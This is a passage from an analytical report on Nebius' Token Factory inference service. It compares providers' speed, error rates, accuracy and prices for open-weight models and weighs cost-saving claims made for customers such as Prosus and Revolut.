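| | Moonshot (High Speed) | 16.3 | $4.42 | 99% | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | Nebius | 16.0 | $4.92 | 99% | 7.5% |
| | Baseten | 12.9 | $3.45 | 97% | 0.0% |

Nebius runs Kimi K3.1 Pro faster than Moonshot, which developed the model, even when customers pay Moonshot for the High Speed version. Baseten was faster than Nebius on all 11 listings for which both providers have task times. The gap ranged from 3% on GLM-5.3-Flash to more than a factor of two on the FAST version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In the median case, Nebius took about a quarter longer.

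Baseten was also more reliable, with an average error rate of 1.3% across its 22 listings. Its two rates above 5% were both for FAST versions: 12.1% on GLM-5.3 and 8.0% on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without reasoning. Fast versions may fail more often in general. If a provider runs them in small batches, each GPU can handle fewer requests at once, so a burst of traffic reaches the limit sooner.

Even so, an error rate of 26.7% is unusually high. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers 15 endpoints for the previous release of the same model, none of them run by Nebius. Their error rates ranged from 0.0% to 10.8% on 1 December.

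A task on the standard DeepSeek model costs almost eight times as much through Nebius as through DeepSeek itself. One likely reason is that providers differ in how much repeated text they recognize as cached input and how much they charge for it.

#### GPT-OSS-120B

GPT-OSS-120B is the best single test of how Nebius compares with other providers, because more of them run it than any other model here. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 providers on 24 November, and the table shows ten of them in order of speed.

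| Provider | Minutes per task | Cost per task | Accuracy | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 0.9 | $0.76 | 92% | 0.7% |
| SambaNova | 3.0 | $0.49 | 99% | 2.2% |
| Groq | 3.7 | $0.32 | 90% | 4.7% |
| Microsoft Azure | 3.8 | $0.35 | 97% | 0.8% |
| Crusoe | 4.9 | $0.12 | 100% | 0.0% |
| Nebius (Base) | 5.9 | $0.35 | 102% | 7.8% |
| Google Vertex | 6.3 | $0.21 | 78% | 0.0% |
| Baseten | 6.6 | $0.24 | 100% | 0.9% |
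| Together AI | 16.6 | $0.35 | 81% | 7.3% |
| DeepInfra | 86.0 | $0.09 | 98% | 31.6% |

Nebius came sixth for speed, and the three fastest providers all design their own chips. Nebius also had the third-highest error rate, after DeepInfra and CoreWeave (11.9%). Crusoe, another young AI cloud company, was faster, cheaper and more reliable. Nebius was two points more accurate than Crusoe, but that difference may be due to chance. Ten days later, Baseten's time had fallen to 5.3 minutes, so a provider can move a place or two in this ranking without any important change.

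### Accuracy

Accuracy is where Nebius does best. The testers had scored seven of its listings by late November, and all were between 98% and 102%.

Two providers can download the same weights and still give answers of different quality. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the accuracy index in August, it found several causes besides quantization. Some providers cut the model off before it finished reasoning, and those with the strictest limits scored at most half the reference score on difficult science questions. Others mishandled the format for calling outside tools. The worst endpoints also tended to produce about half as many tokens as they should have.

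The index has three parts with equal weight: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 very hard academic questions and 25 questions about sets of documents with around 100,000 tokens. The testers run their own copy of each model at the highest recommended precision, with vLLM or SGLang, and compute

accuracy = (tools / tools in reference + questions / questions in reference + documents / documents in reference) / 3

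Some providers of GPT-OSS-120B scored 22% on the tool tasks, while the reference scored 37%. Such a provider gets 59% (22/37) for this part. If it matched the reference on the other two parts, its overall accuracy would be 86%.

Artificial Analysis repeats the tool tasks three times, the academic questions ten times and the document questions 25 times to reduce the effect of chance, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval. A score of 102% most likely means that Nebius' copy of the model is about as good as the reference and did slightly better by luck.

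Nebius runs compressed, four-bit versions of GLM-5.3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open. The reference copies use eight bits for GLM-5.3 and 16 for Muse Spark Open, but Nebius still scored 99% on the first and 100% on the second. Long documents make up a third of the score, so these results offer some reassurance about the losses that Mekala and colleagues found when older four-bit models read long inputs.

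The 99% score is only partly reassuring, because an average can hide a weak part. An endpoint that scored 94% on long documents and 101.5% on each of the other parts would also average 99%. A company that relies on long documents should look for the separate scores or run its own test.

Many of Nebius' competitors are also highly accurate. On Kimi K3, all 11 providers scored between 95% and 101%, and Nebius got 100%. Scores varied much more on GPT-OSS-120B, where Google Vertex got 78% and Together AI 81%. That is a good reason to choose Nebius over those two, despite Nebius' higher error rate.

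### Open software in first place

Top speeds do not appear to require private software. Two months after Eigen's records in March, the cloud company DigitalOcean also reached first place with a service running on the free software vLLM. It ran Qwen3.5 397B faster than the 11 other providers that Artificial Analysis measured, according to vLLM. On DeepSeek V3.2 it reached 230 tokens per second, whereas Eigen had led that model's ranking in March with 82 tokens per second.

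Better hardware may explain part of the difference. DigitalOcean used NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and Nebius didn't say which chips Eigen's endpoints ran on. But vLLM also measured the effect of individual changes on fixed hardware. On DeepSeek V3.2, each layer of the model originally launched about 33 separate kernels. Merging most of them raised single-user speed from 85.8 to 109.3 tokens per second on four GB200 GPUs. On a server with eight B300s, predicting one extra token per pass raised single-user speed from 125 to 234 tokens per second, because about 90% of the predictions were correct.

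The work on Qwen3.5 shows what an optimization specialist does. The model uses an unusual form of normalization, the step that rescales a layer's results. vLLM had a fast, merged kernel for the ordinary form but didn't recognize this one, so the GPUs spent roughly half of decode time combining their partial results by a slower method. The model's answers were still correct, and only a detailed profile of the running software revealed the slowdown. The fix, together with other changes, raised throughput from 6.69 to 7.33 requests per second on a server handling 256 requests at once.

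The vLLM team has added most of these changes to the public code and is preparing the rest. A private stack may therefore give a provider a lead of only a few months on any one model. Engineers from several companies tuned vLLM for each of these models by hand, which supports the view that Nebius was mainly paying for Eigen's team. But a rival without such a team can get much of the benefit by waiting for the next version of vLLM.

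### Looking for Eigen's effect

Nobody has published a test that isolates what Eigen's software adds to Token Factory, although rivals have published tests of this kind. Baseten reported its speed on GPT-OSS-120B before and after adding EAGLE-3, and vLLM measured the effect of merged kernels using the same model and chips.

Nebius offered the Base version of GPT-OSS-120B both before and after the purchase, which allows a rough comparison over time. Among the thirteen providers in the results for both 7 March and 24 November, Nebius ranked ninth for response time in March and fifth for time per task in November.

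That would be expected if Eigen's work had helped, but it is weak evidence. The two measures differ, and the workloads changed in between. Other providers' rankings also changed substantially without their buying Eigen, with Together AI falling from second place to twelfth. Nebius may have changed its GPUs or batch sizes, and it may already have been using some of Eigen's software in March.

Eigen's own endpoints can't supply the missing data, because they were no longer among the listed providers of GPT-OSS-120B in November. Their speed measurements, which began at 911 tokens per second, therefore don't continue under the new definition of speed. Nebius also plans to run Vera Rubin GPUs and Groq 3 LPX racks on the same platform. That will make future comparisons harder still, because any speed gain in 2027 could come from the new chips, from Eigen or from both.

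### Hundreds of millions of requests?

At launch, Nebius promised 99.9% uptime "even for workloads exceeding hundreds of millions of requests per minute". Prosus, the heaviest user it named, averages up to 139 million tokens per minute. If requests averaged 1,000 tokens, counting both prompt and answer, that would be about 139,000 requests per minute.

A workload of 100 million requests per minute, the least that the promise could mean, would be about 720 times as large as Prosus'. It would come to 100 billion tokens per minute, or 144 trillion per day. If each chip processed 38,497 tokens per second, as in SemiAnalysis' test of GPT-OSS-120B, this workload would need about 43,000 chips and Prosus' about 60. Larger models would need many more chips for both workloads, but the ratio would stay the same.

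Nebius almost certainly meant tokens. On its product page for the inference service, it makes nearly the same promise for dedicated endpoints but gives the figure as "hundreds of millions of tokens per minute". That figure is believable because traffic is rarely even, and Prosus would pass 200 million tokens per minute whenever its load was 44% above the daily average. Neither version of the claim has independent support, since Artificial Analysis tests only shared endpoints and sends them far less traffic than that.

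## Does it save customers money?

Using an open-weight model on Token Factory can be far cheaper than using a proprietary model, but most of that saving probably comes from the open-weight model itself, which many other companies also host.

When companies claim savings, they tend to combine three separate changes. The customer can move from a proprietary model to an open-weight one. The provider can serve the same model more efficiently, which is what Nebius bought Eigen to do. The customer can also switch to a smaller model, often after fine-tuning it for one task. These savings multiply. If an open model costs a third as much, more efficient serving cuts that by 30%, and a smaller model halves the remainder, the bill falls by 88%. A provider can then credit its platform with the full 88%, although its own software contributed only the 30% cut.

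### What a million tokens cost to produce

The hardware cost depends on two numbers:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware price × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600)

A GPU that costs $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens per second makes 3.6 million tokens an hour, which works out to about $0.83 per million tokens. If better software doubles its output, the cost falls to about $0.42.

SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* estimates what it costs to run GPT-OSS-120B on NVIDIA's B200. It assumes a very large cloud company that owns its chips, at $1.73 per chip-hour, and a workload with about eight input tokens for every output token. A million tokens, input and output combined, cost $0.021 when each user receives 155 tokens per second, $0.036 at 243 and $0.076 at 330.

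Nebius charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for this model, according to OpenRouter's *Nebius Token Factory*, a page on a marketplace that resells access to many providers. With eight input tokens per output token, the average price is $0.20 per million tokens, or between 2.6 and 9.5 times the hardware cost. Much of the difference isn't profit, because Nebius probably pays more for its hardware than the largest cloud companies do, its GPUs are not always fully used, and it has engineers to pay.

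### Who keeps the gain

Suppose the provider in the $3 example sells its tokens at $1 per million. It takes in $3.60 an hour and keeps $0.60. If new software doubles the output and the price stays the same, the provider keeps $4.20 an hour. If the provider halves the price instead, it still keeps $0.60 and its customers get the whole gain.

Cutting prices helps a provider fill idle GPUs, but Nebius said it had sold all its capacity in August, so lower prices would mostly have attracted customers it couldn't serve. But competition limits how much of any savings from the technology Nebius can keep. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* counts 24 companies that serve GLM-5.3, and customers can switch between many such services with small changes to their code.

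Nebius does not appear to have cut its list prices since it bought Eigen. GPT-OSS-120B, Hermes 4 405B and Qwen3 30B Instruct each cost the same in OpenRouter's November listing as in Nebius' January 2026 price list.

Hardware became much more expensive over the same period. Nebius raised its hourly price for an H100 from $2.95 to $3.85 in June, according to *Nebius Pockets a GPU Rental Hike* (2026), and to $4.50 on 1 October, according to *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) by Spheron, a competitor. After this 53% rise, a company running a model on rented H100s would need to generate 53% more tokens per hour to keep its cost per token unchanged. Token Factory's customers may therefore have benefited from some of the efficiency gain by avoiding a price increase. Alternatively, Nebius may not revise the prices of older models very often.

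The shortage affects the whole market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

High rents also affect the price Nebius will accept for tokens, since it could rent out the same chip instead. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists a B200 at $8.50 an hour. At the speeds SemiAnalysis measured, a fully used B200 running GPT-OSS-120B would bring in about $16.50 an hour from tokens if each user received 155 tokens per second, but $4.55 if each received 330. Selling tokens earns more than renting only if the chip stays fairly busy and users don't need very fast output.

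NVIDIA gives a much more optimistic example, in which an H100 earns about $18,400 a year from rent or $157,680 from selling tokens, assuming a rent of $3 an hour and a price of $1 per million tokens. With Nebius' rent of $4.50 and the average GPT-OSS-120B price of $0.20, those figures become about $27,600 and $31,500, a difference of only about $3,900.

According to GuruFocus' *Microsoft-Backed Nebius Just Fired a Shot at Amazon and Google*, Chernin has said that Token Factory is meant to reach more large companies as well as lift margins.

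### When a dedicated endpoint becomes cheaper

A customer with enough traffic can pay for GPUs by the hour instead of by the token. Nebius' public price data doesn't include prices for dedicated endpoints, so the rental price of a GPU is the best available substitute. The break-even volume, in tokens per day, is the daily cost of the hardware divided by the average price per token.

A dedicated endpoint on one B200 costs $204 a day. At $0.20 per million tokens, GPT-OSS-120B would have to process more than 1.02 billion tokens a day for the endpoint to be cheaper than paying per token. On an H100, which can also hold the model, the threshold would be 540 million. Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, so each exchange would have to use almost 13,000 tokens to reach the B200 threshold.

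The chip also has to be able to process about a billion tokens a day, or roughly 11,800 per second around the clock. The table compares this rate with the throughput of one B200, estimated from SemiAnalysis' figures.

| Speed for each user, tokens per second | Most the chip can process, tokens per second | Cost per million at $8.50 an hour, if always full | Share of capacity needed to break even |
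|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 22,900 | $0.10 | 52% |
| 243 | 13,300 | $0.18 | 88% |
| 330 | 6,300 | $0.37 | More than it has |

Idle hours make it harder to break even. If all the traffic arrives in 12 hours but the endpoint runs for 24, the customer still needs 1.02 billion tokens a day. The chip would have to process 23,600 tokens per second, slightly more than it can handle even at the lowest speed in the table. Switching the endpoint off for the other 12 hours halves the break-even volume to 510 million tokens a day, but Nebius warns that a GPU may not be available when the customer restarts it.

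Adding a second replica for safety doubles the break-even volume. The volume also doubles if the comparison is with batch processing, which Nebius sells at half price. A discount for a long commitment lowers the break-even volume.

Large dense models are a worse case. The 70-billion-parameter model in Nebius' own example keeps at least four H100s running, which now costs $432 a day. To break even at the January price for Llama 3.3 70B, with the same mix of input and output, the customer would need to process 2.7 billion tokens a day, or 7,800 per second on each GPU. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second can't process more than about 7,100 tokens per second. Even at the old H100 price of $2.95, the GPUs would have had to run at 72% of that theoretical limit day and night.

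Nebius' *Run open models at production scale* recommends dedicated endpoints for sustained traffic, but most customers who choose one will do so to control the region or run their own weights, and they will pay extra for it.

### Prosus and the factor of 26

In its launch release, Nebius said Prosus had achieved "up to 26x cost reductions compared to proprietary models". It didn't name the proprietary models or the open ones that replaced them. It also didn't specify the task, the quality of the results, or whether the figure applied to all of Prosus' traffic or only to an unusually favourable part.

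Switching to a smaller model can produce a ratio this large without any special software. Grok 4.5, a proprietary model, costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*. Those prices are 40 and 30 times, respectively, what Nebius charged for GPT-OSS-20B in January. GPT-OSS-20B is much less capable but may be good enough for sorting messages or writing short texts.

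One of Prosus' uses suggests that the comparison may also overstate the saving. PyData Amsterdam's *Profitability AI* announces a talk by Floris Fok, an engineer at Prosus, on personalized push notifications that use 130 billion tokens a day and reach nearly half of Brazil's population. The announcement doesn't name the model's host. At $0.10 per million tokens, this would cost $13,000 a day. At 26 times that price, it would cost $338,000 a day, or about $123 million a year. Prosus would surely have sent fewer notifications at that price, so some of the saving may be relative to a bill that nobody would have paid. Fok's own measure, a cost per order of less than 10 cents, is more useful to a business, but the announcement gives no earlier figure to compare it with.

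Higgsfield AI, a video company quoted in the same release, praised Nebius for cost-efficient scaling but gave no number.

### Two explanations for the same 70%

Nebius also said at launch that its fine-tuning and distillation tools cut inference costs and response times "by up to 70%", but it named no customer or model and gave no baseline. In a 2026 interview reported by 张 in *“AI云新贵”Nebius CEO*, Chernin also used the 70% figure, but he credited distillation and, instead of fine-tuning, speculative decoding and better caching, which speed up the same model.

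A 70% cut is plausible for a smaller model. In January, Llama 3.1 8B cost 85% less per token than Llama 3.3 70B. But a fine-tuned model now needs a dedicated endpoint, and a single H100 costs $108 a day. At the January price, $108 would have bought 675 million tokens from the shared 70B model. A company using fewer tokens than that each day would have paid more after fine-tuning the small model, even though each token took much less computation.

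### Revolut

Nebius' *Revolut on the Inference Frontier* describes Revolut's AI agents, which investigate possible financial crime and handle about two million tasks a month. The agents first ran on proprietary models. Revolut expected prices to fall, but its token use grew and its costs went up.

Revolut then tried open models for the steps that used the most tokens. DeepSeek R1 couldn't accept enough text at once, and Kimi K2 had unstable usage limits under load. Kimi K2.5 reasoned well at "roughly one third the cost out of the box", and Revolut moved it to dedicated endpoints to keep it stable. That figure is probably the best single estimate of how much changing models saved. However, Nebius doesn't name the proprietary model, publish the quality tests or say whether the figure includes the dedicated endpoints.

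Revolut also redesigned the work so that its agents now narrow down a case using structured data before a model reads large amounts of text, and can pass documents between steps without loading them into the model. These changes would have lowered the bill on a proprietary model too. The account contains no measurement of a tenfold saving, although Nebius ends it by calling open models one way to achieve "10x cost efficiency", which readers could easily take for Revolut's result.

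Customers may save more on staff work than on tokens. Nebius says money-laundering investigations used to need up to six interventions by staff and now need close to one.

A demonstration at Nebius' 2026 conference comes closer to separating the effects. *AI Agent时代的云基础设施是怎样的？* (董) describes how Devang Sachdev, a Nebius vice president, showed an agent that checks medical compliance. The original version cost $657 per task, while a version with open models, better search, a database, safety checks and monitoring cost $24. Sachdev also said that replacing GPT-5.5 with an open model cut costs by 95%. If this refers to the same agent, changing the model reduced the cost to about $33, and the other improvements saved only about $9 more. The seller gave the demonstration, and it included no quality scores, but it supports the view that the choice of model matters most.

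Customers of other providers report the same kind of savings. In NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models*, the healthcare company Sully.ai says it cut its costs by 90% after leaving a closed model.

### The same models at other providers

Since anyone can host these models, a customer should compare Nebius with other hosts as well as with OpenAI. The table gives list prices per million tokens, with the input price before the output price. The figures for other hosts come from Doubleword's *Models & Pricing* and, for GPT-OSS-120B, from LLMReference's *gpt-oss-120b*.

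| Model | Nebius | Other providers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.15 / $0.60 | Fireworks, Groq and Together AI: the same; Google Vertex: $0.09 / $0.36; Cloudflare: $0.35 / $0.75 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | Doubleword: the same |
| Muse Spark Open | $1.25 / $4.25 | Doubleword: the same |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.30 / $1.20 | Doubleword: $0.15 / $0.60 |

Nebius' prices are ordinary. Completing a task with GPT-OSS-120B costs $0.35 on Nebius, which ties it with Amazon, Microsoft and Together AI for ninth among the 15 providers that Artificial Analysis compares. CoreWeave costs about $0.07 per task, though it had more failed requests.

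The price of repeated input, which list prices leave out, could explain why a task on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs almost eight times as much through Nebius as through DeepSeek itself. Artificial Analysis' comparison with Grok gives the same list price for this model as Nebius charges, but it also gives a price for repeated, or cached, input of $0.006 per million tokens, a fiftieth of the normal $0.30. Suppose an agent reads 15.4 million tokens over a long session, 91% of them repeated, and writes 100,000. The task costs $4.74 without a discount for repeated input, the same as the average task on Nebius, and about $0.62 with the cached price.

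The token counts in this example are invented to fit, so they don't prove that Nebius gives no discount for cached tokens on this model. But it seems to give none on at least one other model, Nemotron 3 Nano. Artificial Analysis calculates a blended price with 70% cached input, and its figure for Nemotron 3 Nano on Nebius works out only if cached tokens cost as much as new ones. For anyone planning to run agents, it's worth asking about this discount before comparing anything else.

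### Why price per token misleads

A model that charges $1 per million tokens and needs five million for a task costs more than one that charges $4 and needs one million. Artificial Analysis' tests of Nebius in late November contain several surprises of this kind:

| Model on Nebius | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per task | Intelligence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | $4.38 | 47 |
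| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.30 / $1.20 | $4.74 | 32 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.45 | 29 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, with reasoning | $0.45 / $3 | $1.98 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, without reasoning | $0.45 / $3 | $2.33 | 10 |

DeepSeek cost 8% more per task than Kimi, even though its tokens cost about a seventh as much. MiniMax scored almost as well as DeepSeek for a tenth of the cost. Turning off Qwen's reasoning, which should save tokens, made the average task more expensive, perhaps because the model took more steps.

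Input prices can matter more than output prices for agents. In Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)とGLM-5.2 (max)*, GLM-5.3 generates 71,000 output tokens per task. At $4.40 per million, those tokens account for $0.31 of the $2.01 total, and the rest is input.

The saving from leaving proprietary models also varies widely when measured per task. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 at $0.94 per task and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04, a difference of 10%. In August, The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* reported that a task cost about $0.03 with V4-Flash and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, about 100 times as much, though the two models differ greatly in ability.

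Many developers have found the price difference worthwhile. Open models' share of the tokens processed on OpenRouter rose from 34% in January to 65% in June 2026, according to a Citi note quoted in an analysis on Euronext's site. But the makers of closed models can cut prices too. After OpenAI cut its prices, GPT-5.6 Luna cost less per task than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about as capable, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. A company that switched to an open model because of last year's prices would have to compare costs again.
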